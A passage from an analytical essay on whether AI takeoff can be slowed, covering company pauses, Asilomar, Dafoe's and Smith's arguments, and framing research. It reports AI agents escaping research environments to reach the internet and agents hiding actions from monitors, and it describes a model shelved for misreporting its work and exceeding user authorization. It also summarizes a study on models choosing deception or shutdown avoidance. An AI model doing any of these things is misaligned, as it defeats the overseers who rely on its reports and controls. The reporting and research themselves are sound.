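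OpenAI's two-week pause in August applied to the latest models it meant to release, and covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the July incident and to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be a very capable hacker. When the company published these reasons on 18 August, the two weeks were over, but its largest planned training run was still on hold. Other research continued. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later, the company began releasing Astra to a limited group of organizations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

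It is unclear how much of this was a response to outside pressure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the company's statement that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." In September, however, OpenAI described the pause as acting on a safety commitment after that incident. The company writes "we" throughout, so an outsider cannot tell whether the chief executive, the board or the safety staff ordered the pause.

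The pause led to lasting changes. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it processes, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to stop the activity. Stopping a run is now part of their job, but they depend on automated systems to alert them, and OpenAI expects that models will soon do most of its security work, including defense against other models.

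OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. A laboratory that monitored everything with a fixed stock of chips would have about 83 percent of its former capacity left. That is a real loss, but if the supply of chips triples every year, as it has recently, two months of growth make up for it.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the September pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and some agents reached the live internet. The company repaired the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October. It announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In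 a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

Neither pause is a strong test of the claim that competition decides the pace. Vinge's argument from competition implies that companies won't give up an advantage, which is consistent with their pausing to fix a problem. OpenAI also had reasons of its own to stop, since a company whose models break into other people's systems can expect lawsuits and investigations.

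The shelved model is a better test, because OpenAI gave up an advantage by not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing demanding tasks without help. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, calls the decision to shelve it a rare case of a large developer abandoning a release over safety. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) explains that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorized. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products.

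Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off. A model that keeps strictly within its limits also tends to give up when it meets an obstacle. Someone has to decide how much overstepping to accept in exchange for persistence, and another company might have accepted more and released the model.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percent on a test of work by AI agents, at less than a third of the cost. It was the first model OpenAI had released to the public that was rated "High" for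 AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

OpenAI skipped GPT-6.1 and seven weeks later sold GPT-6.2, which was more useful for AI research. GPT-6.2's results on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, preferably run by outsiders, would help show whether it is also better behaved. Shelving a release is an indirect way to slow a takeoff, because a company can refuse to sell a model and still use it for research, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2 in *AI 2027*.

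### A promise with a condition

Anthropic's decision in February is the clearest sign that competition affects the pace of development. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic withdrew that promise in a new version of its safety policy and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

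The condition allows only shorter pauses when rivals are closer, however dangerous the models are. Suppose a company is six months ahead and regards three months as a significant lead. If it pauses while its rival continues at the usual speed, its lead falls to three months after three months, and it may start again. A company in second place would never pause.

The condition has some merit. If a careful company stops and a careless one overtakes it, the world loses the careful company's influence and gains little time. But the company has to judge for itself how large its lead is and how careless its rivals are, and it has a stake in both answers. In its September statement, OpenAI promised to slow or stop work on systems that it could not sufficiently safeguard. The statement does not mention rivals, but it leaves the company to judge what is sufficient.

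In September, the slogan "pacing the frontier" for slowing down together came from a letter of that name and an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to Telling the Future's summary of the essay, Amodei asked AI companies to let outside safety organizations examine their internal models, agree on standards and improve their models more slowly, and press for strong international agreements. Altman agreed and promised outside access at OpenAI too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right."

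Anthropic committed itself to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, a step that slows it little. The steps that would slow it a lot depend on other companies and on governments, which is consistent with the policy it had adopted in February. METR visited Anthropic and found progress about twice as fast as a year earlier. The visit ended less than seven weeks after the essay appeared, so the call for a slower pace came from a company that was speeding up. This doesn't show that Amodei was insincere, because seven weeks is too short for an agreement among rivals to take effect.

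Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined a White House accord on 29 September, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police." The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nothing in the accord is legally enforceable. A company can have excellent controls and still double its speed every year, though auditors may uncover dangers that lead it to slow down. President Trump said the same day that he would never "stifle" AI.

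Meanwhile, other executives decided to go faster. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. At the rate first planned, the four companies would have spent about $22 billion during the 11 days of OpenAI's second pause.

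In takeoff stories, such figures usually appear as a trend line. The spending behind them is also the largest human decision on the list, because the supply of computing power is one of the main terms in the economists' feedback equation. It affects later decisions too: a half-used data center loses money, so people who have paid for one have a stronger reason to oppose the next pause.

### Asilomar

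Biologists once stopped a line of research before it had hurt anyone. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues were alarmed, and he postponed it. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The first kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the second would give them DNA from animal viruses.

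As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and replaced it with rules. Experiments that seemed more dangerous needed stronger containment, and a few had to wait. For many experiments, researchers would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into guidelines that bound anyone it funded. It relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 the United States had approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

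The Asilomar moratorium delayed biologists' experiments by seven months, but it also changed how they worked. They resumed with safeguards that many laboratories had not used before. It is therefore misleading to judge a pause only by whether it prevented a technology, which this one was not meant to do.

The conditions were favorable, though. Only a modest number of laboratories could do the work, many of them depended on the same source of money, and hardly any companies were waiting to sell the results. No government believed that it would lose a war if its biologists waited until February. The organizers had left biological weapons off the agenda, which also excluded the kind of rivalry that is the main worry in takeoff stories.

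### Temptations resisted

AI Impacts, a research group that often uses historical comparisons to think about AI, has looked for cases with more at stake. Its project on resisted technological temptations covers technologies that people avoided or approached slowly even though someone had a strong incentive to pursue them. Jeffrey Heninger studied three in depth, and Rick Korzekwa (2023) drew the lessons in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*.

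One case is solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Researchers have been reluctant to try it even on a small scale. A Harvard team planned to test some equipment on a balloon over Sweden in 2021, without releasing any particles, but canceled the flight after objections from Sámi and environmental groups. The university ended the project in 2024.

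Another is the human challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. Such a trial might have shortened the wait for vaccines in 2020, when COVID-19 was killing thousands of people every week. Thousands of people volunteered, but the first trial that deliberately infected people with the virus began in Britain in 2021, after vaccines were in use.

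The third case is nuclear power in the United States, where utilities canceled more than a hundred planned reactors from the 1970s onward. Public opposition and stricter rules contributed, as did rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand.

Korzekwa puts the value at stake in these cases at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars. He concludes that social norms can be a strong deterrent, especially when combined with enforced rules, and that scientists have unusual influence while a technology is young. He also thinks that limiting the use of a technology slows its development, because technologies get cheaper as people build more of them. This last point applies less well to AI that does AI research, since the laboratory that builds it also uses it.

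He adds that it is unclear who could have collected all that value, which matters a great deal for the comparison with AI. If one country cools the planet, its rivals get cooler too. A faster vaccine trial would have helped everyone who later received the vaccine, while the people who ran it would have taken the blame if a volunteer had died. In both cases, those who abstained lost little to a competitor, whereas an AI company that abstains may lose customers, staff and investors within months.

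These cases rule out the view that people always build whatever is possible and valuable, but they can't show how often people resist, because AI Impacts looked for cases of resistance. A fair estimate would need a list of all tempting technologies, including the many people adopted without hesitation and those they dropped so early that nobody remembers them. Each case also happened only once, so nobody can rerun the 1970s without the antinuclear movement to see how many reactors American utilities would have canceled anyway because of cost.

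The evidence from 2026 is even narrower. Most of it comes from two American companies over a few months, and those companies supplied much of it themselves. The claim that one of their pauses "only delayed" a takeoff is another of Danto's narrative sentences, because it describes the pause in terms of an event that has not happened.

### Dafoe: abstainers do not last

Most defenders of technological determinism never explain what would force people along a fixed path. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism in 2015, which he called military–economic adaptationism. In his account, societies differ in the technologies they adopt and in how they organize themselves around them. Some of these choices make a society richer or stronger in war, so it expands and others copy it. A society that refuses to copy it may keep its customs for a while, but eventually a rival conquers it,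 outproduces it or frightens it into changing course. This can happen even if nobody wants the result and each society deliberates freely.

Japan's rulers restricted firearms and foreign contact from the seventeenth century, and kept the restrictions for more than two hundred years because no strong enemy was near. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army, railways and heavy industry.

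Dafoe accepts that people choose, but argues that how much their choices explain depends on scale. A historian who studies one laboratory for one year will find disagreements, accidents and rejected options, while one who compares continents over centuries will find that the survivors look much alike. His argument answers the critics better than Vinge's does because it accepts nearly everything they have shown. Johnson and Verdicchio can point to a human decision at every step, and Dafoe can answer that competition determined which decisions lasted.

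It also means that OpenAI's pauses can't refute his argument. One pause of two weeks and another of 11 days are far too short for a rival to drive a company out, and in November OpenAI was still beating Anthropic's best model on at least one test. Evidence against his mechanism would be a developer holding back substantially, and for a long time, without losing out to rivals.

Biological weapons partly fit Vinge's argument. President Nixon ended the American program in 1969, and most countries later joined a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly built a huge program, as the argument predicts. Yet the United States outlasted the Soviet Union. Similarly, France kept building nuclear reactors until they supplied about 70 percent of its electricity, but it did not overtake the United States.

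Dafoe has a good answer, though, because in both cases the abstainers had a substitute. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and plenty of coal and gas to burn. A country that cannot defend itself or power its factories loses out to its competitors, but how it does these things matters much less. Abstaining from AI would therefore depend on whether anything could substitute for machines that do research. If such machines sped up every science at once, as takeoff stories claim, it is hard to think of a substitute. If they mostly sped up programming and mathematics, a country that adopted them late would have a disadvantage it could live with.

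His mechanism also requires the technology to benefit whoever adopts it. Guns help an army because they shoot where soldiers point them. A superintelligence that nobody controls would not strengthen its owner, so competition would not favor the owner over those who abstained. But this would hold rivals back only if they recognized it beforehand. Anthropic changed its promise because of what competitors might do, before it had lost ground to any of them by pausing. Fear of losing affects decisions much sooner than actual losses do, and it can do so even when winning would bring no benefit.

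Finally, competition has this force only where nobody can make the competitors stop together. In 1976, American biologists had a common funder, which made the rules binding on all its grant holders at once. The US government could do the same for AI companies in the United States but has so far asked for voluntary promises instead. No such authority exists between the United States and China, so they would need a treaty that each could check. Dafoe's argument is therefore strongest for competition between states and weaker for competition between companies in one country, where the lack of a binding rule is the government's decision.

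### Smith: a few extra years

The economist Noah Smith made a blunter version of the case in November 2026. If an intelligence explosion is possible, he wrote in his newsletter Noahpinion, "it's going to happen." He argues that AI will reach the level of ability needed to set one off as long as it keeps improving, and that slowing down changes only the date. At half the present speed, an explosion due in 2028 would come in 2030, and one due in 2032 would come in 2037. To prevent it, people would have to halt progress completely. Smith is more hopeful than Vinge that frightened people could slow AI down, but he does not believe they will halt it.

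Halving the speed of progress doubles the time left before the threshold, so it adds as much time as remained at the old speed. Slowing down early therefore gains more time than slowing down late, and a laboratory three months from the threshold gains only three months. By the same reasoning, a pause gains at most its own length. OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days, and less than that for the company as a whole, because some research continued during the first.

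The cases of 2026 mostly support him. In each, the work resumed or never stopped. People changed how they trained models, what they monitored and which version they sold, but nobody stopped trying to build more capable models or using AI to do it.

His conclusion is weaker than his arithmetic because he assumes that all progress in AI leads toward the explosion, so that only stopping all of it would help. But an explosion requires AI to take over AI research, and people could in principle forbid that while still improving AI for medicine or accounting. Better models would make it easier for more people to break the ban every year, though, so it would have to keep getting stricter. Asilomar's rules, by contrast, became looser because the danger turned out to be smaller than the biologists had feared.

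People would also still have choices after the threshold. An explosion depends on computing power, and in the economists' model, halving the supply makes each doubling of software quality take more than twice as long. Smith would probably answer that no one will halve it, and with $725 billion going toward expanding it, he has a point. But that is a prediction about what investors and governments will do, and calling an explosion "possible" doesn't establish it.

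Smith also considers a future in which AI improves quickly but steadily, without an explosion. He thinks this future might be nearly as dangerous, but he grants that slowing down could work there by giving safety research time to catch up. His objection to a slower pace therefore applies only if an explosion is coming. Smith is unsure which future to expect, and anyone who shares that uncertainty has a reason to want a slower pace, unless its drawbacks are large.

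He jokes that people could spend the extra years with their loved ones and try some new restaurants, since safety research would fall hopelessly behind once an explosion began. How useful a delay is depends on whether people know what to do with it. Seven months were enough for the biologists because they had a specific safeguard in mind, a bacterium that would die outside the laboratory, and knew roughly how to make one. OpenAI's staff used 11 days to find and repair flaws in a network. Experts have not agreed on what the equivalent repair would be for a machine that does its own research, so they can't say whether two years would be enough to make it.

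## What the stories do to those who hear them

Most voters and legislators who would decide on a delay know about takeoff only from the stories. Critics say the stories harm them by drawing attention away from the damage AI already does and by making them feel that nothing can be decided. Either claim could be true without the other, since a person who thinks only about superintelligence may campaign hard for a ban, and one who worries only about biased software may feel helpless.

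### Distraction from present harms

The first complaint became prominent in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in which *Nature*'s editors told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today."

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that such stories draw attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, recruiting 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the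 *New York Times*, so that the writing quality would be similar across topics.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows the change in the average rating among people who read the headlines about existential risk.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
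|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, chance alone would produce three or four apparent effects at the usual 5 percent threshold, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, only the two results in the first row and the +0.18 below them were statistically significant. The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing catastrophe, and in the first experiment they also raised concern about present harms.

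The −0.42 narrowly missed the significance threshold (a corrected P value of 0.051). If that effect is real, people who read about extinction thought present harms would matter slightly less. But the third experiment was larger and found a small change in the other direction. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that the evidence of distraction is not consistent. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, saying the distraction claim "simply is not true."

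The experiments measured how concerned participants were about present harms, not how much attention they paid to them. Asking participants to rate these harms reminded them that the harms exist, so they could express concern about harms they would otherwise overlook.

Concern can also grow without limit, but space on a front page and hours in a legislature are limited. An editor who leads with extinction moves another story off the page, even if no reader becomes less worried about bias. Five headlines in one sitting can't show what years of coverage do to editors, committees or research funders. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential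 plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible.

Somebody could count hearings or articles, but they would need to separate the share about present harms from the number. Suppose a legislature holds ten hearings on AI in one year, all on present harms, and thirty the next year, half on present harms and half on extinction. A critic of the stories would cite the fall in the share of hearings on present harms from 100 to 50 percent, while a defender would cite the rise in their number from ten to fifteen.

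Causation is also hard to establish. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises and questions each step. For example, talk of extinction may have contributed little to the boom in AI investment, because ChatGPT could have caused both. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible when a speaker discusses only future systems and plays down present harms.

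According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

### Does anyone feel that nothing can be decided?

The second complaint holds only if takeoff stories persuade people that advanced AI is inevitable, and if this belief makes them less willing to support regulation. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of either claim. Researchers could give two groups the same forecast, telling one that it "will" happen and the other that it will happen "if companies keep paying for it", and then offer both groups a chance to write to their representatives.

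Surveys give a rough idea of what people expect. In the Swedish survey *When Will AI Transform Society* (2025), many respondents put human-level AI and uncontrollable superintelligent AI more than 20 years away, and most thought five of the survey's scenarios would never happen. YouGov (2026) found that 22 percent of Americans agreed with a statement by Yudkowsky that if anybody builds a superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, while 54 percent agreed with Altman that AI will change jobs in the way earlier technologies did. These answers don't suggest that the public is convinced a takeoff is coming, though questions about dates or dangers don't measure whether people think it is inevitable.

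In interviews for *Is there a role for artificial intelligence in end-of-life care*, caregivers and hospice staff said that AI would inevitably affect society and that people should prepare for it. One 65-year-old caregiver was scared of what the world would look like in five or ten years, but added, "Maybe they get a handle on it." This caregiver thought that AI was coming and that its control was still undecided, and a survey that measured only whether people think AI is inevitable would miss the second belief.

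People who fear AI don't seem to be resigned to it either. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), people who found current rules too weak had a 59.8 percent chance of being strongly concerned that AI could become uncontrollable, compared with 28.7 percent for those who found the rules appropriate. These figures are correlations, so fear may lead people to want stricter rules, or distrust of governments and companies may lead to both. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used American data from 2023 to examine who supports slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it, but its predictors were trust and perceived risk, not belief in inevitability.

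Americans also say they want something done about AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three quarters of 2,000 adults wanted strong regulation, though the institute itself campaigns for it. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in early 2026, 49 percent opposed new data centers in their area and 21 percent supported them. People who oppose a data center presumably think someone could still decide not to build it. But support for regulation might be even higher without the stories, so these results don't rule out an effect.

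Experiments show that a short text can change such opinions. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement about AI and automation, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. Among those who read none, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

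Statements that were not pessimistic, however, made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Readers of the balanced statement therefore wanted more intervention but were less inclined to ask for it, which is roughly what critics of takeoff stories would predict. Resignation is only one possible reason. Each statement ended with the politician promising to act, so readers may have thought somebody was already dealing with the problem. Willingness is also a poor guide to behavior, since about 43 percent of the sample said they would sign a petition and about 3 percent did.

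Other framing experiments found similar effects on opinion. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that good news about AI and the environment lowered support for regulation among 2,142 Americans. In an older experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues), people who read about AI as a Pandora's box supported it less than people who read about it as social progress. The Pandora's box image suggests that AI is harmful, but also that it can't be undone, which might make readers give up. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two ideas.

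The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for advocates, comes closest to testing the critics' remedy. The researchers explained to participants how people choose and clean the training data, write and test the programs, and interpret the results. In survey experiments, this explanation made people less inclined to think that AI can function without humans. Some participants in focus groups and interviews had argued that AI thinks for itself and might take over. They seemed reassured when they read that it isn't conscious, and then talked about AI as something people can control.

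This supports the view that people are more likely to see a choice when somebody points out who is making it, but the guide gives no effect sizes. Part of the research, described in the FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), compared the same people's answers before and after they read a definition, so some may have repeated what they had just read. The reassurance about consciousness also doesn't address Good's argument, which requires a machine that can design better machines, not one that is aware of anything. Advocates who calm people this way may replace one misunderstanding with another.

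Stories about extinction may fail to move people for reasons unrelated to inevitability. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, aroused more concern. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between extinction stories and their own lives. Most of the researchers work for groups that want to mobilize the public, so they have a professional interest in which message works.

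### Two audiences in the field

None of these experiments followed people who had lived with a takeoff story for years. The anthropologist Beth Singler did fieldwork among two groups of such people and found hope in one and despair in the other.

The first was a two-day transhumanist conference at an old British university, where about 50 or 60 people, mostly young white men, listened to talks on ending suffering through technology. One speaker told the young academics in the audience that they should "not just be writing articles in journals." The program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a match held during the conference. Another speaker was pleased because he had won a bet about when a machine would do so. Somebody who had watched the same match wrote "NOW I'm scared" on Twitter.

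The second group was LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded, where Singler mostly read without taking part. In 2010 a member called Roko argued there that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. On that reasoning, hearing the argument put a person in danger. Yudkowsky banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers. The ban probably helped to spread the idea. Eight years later, a Twitter user who took up the idea wrote of choosing not to bring children into such a future.

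Singler explains this anxiety as a response to "mind out of place," a mind that people perceive where they don't expect one. She also compares takeoff stories to prophecy, which warns people in order to change what they do. Some members of these circles who believed an enormous change was coming became more active. Some promised a tenth of their income to charity, and others worked on making AI safe. Singler and Eiviler later listed apocalypticism as one of several themes in this field, alongside public opinion and religious language about AI, in *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion*.

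Singler's fieldwork followed people who had sought out the story, discussed it with others and made plans around it, whereas participants in Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiment read a few headlines that someone else had picked. This difference could explain why some people seem to feel they must act on the story while others seem unmoved. But people who go to a transhumanist conference may be unusually active to begin with, and the fieldwork has no comparison group of people who never heard the story. The tweets are even harder to interpret because many were jokes.

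### Does talk of a race start one?

Officials are a much smaller audience, but they can act on a story directly. O'Sullivan argues that belief in superintelligence attracts the money to build it, and talk of a race could work similarly between countries. American officials who hear that China is racing might spend more and relax their rules. Chinese officials who saw this might do the same, which would give the Americans evidence that China is racing.

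Fisher and Severini argue that belief in a transformative AI pressures people to build it first. Waiting looks reckless to anyone who believes that whoever builds it first will gain a lasting advantage. They present this pressure as a consequence of the belief but do not measure it.

There is good evidence that these stories reach officials. In late May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed steps toward global governance of AI, which he presented as a response to such warnings. Fisher and Severini note that he treated the statement as the view of experts in general, and so skipped the question of whether AI will transform society at all. *Big bang, low bar* records that existential risk also came up at the White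 House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain's AI Safety Summit that November.

These responses were about safety and cooperation, the opposite of a race. They are also weaker evidence of influence than they look, since officials can cite a famous statement to support what they already planned to do.

The effects of talk of a race are less well documented. Anthropic pointed to competitors when it gave up its promise to pause, but those competitors were selling rival products, which explains the pressure without any story. The public is only partly receptive to such talk. A Pew Research Center survey (2026) found that about four in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI, while 22 percent said it was not too important or not important at all. The survey doesn't show where those opinions came from or whether any official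 acted on them.

The Cold War shows what better evidence would look like. During the 1960 campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. By the autumn of 1961, American intelligence had found that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the gap favored the United States. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Historians can compare what officials believed with what was true because they have the intelligence estimates and the budgets. Even so, it is hard to say how much of the buildup the talk caused, since the US Air Force wanted the missiles anyway. To show that talk of an AI race is bringing one about, someone would need similar records from both governments, with signs that officials sped up because they believed something about the other side that was false at the time. Until such records are available,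 the idea that talk of a race is self-fulfilling is a reasonable conjecture.

### Stories in the training text

Takeoff stories also end up in the text that companies use to train language models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a small model that differed only in their training text about AI. They then gave each version situations with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning that it went against the developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. Some of the situations came from *AI 2027*, including one based on Agent-4's plan for a successor loyal to itself. The version trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Filtering out most text about AI lowered this to 31 percent. Adding invented documents about badly behaved AI, at about 1 percent of the training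 text, raised it to 51 percent, while the same amount about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9 percent. Those documents described situations like the ones in the test, so the researchers also used questions without matching documents. On these, misaligned choices stayed at 40 percent with the bad examples but fell to 6 percent with the good ones. Choosing between two written answers is very different from acting in the world, and developers normally train a model further before they release it. After such training, the version with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time and the ordinary version 34 percent, but the version with bad examples also chose it less often than the ordinary one.
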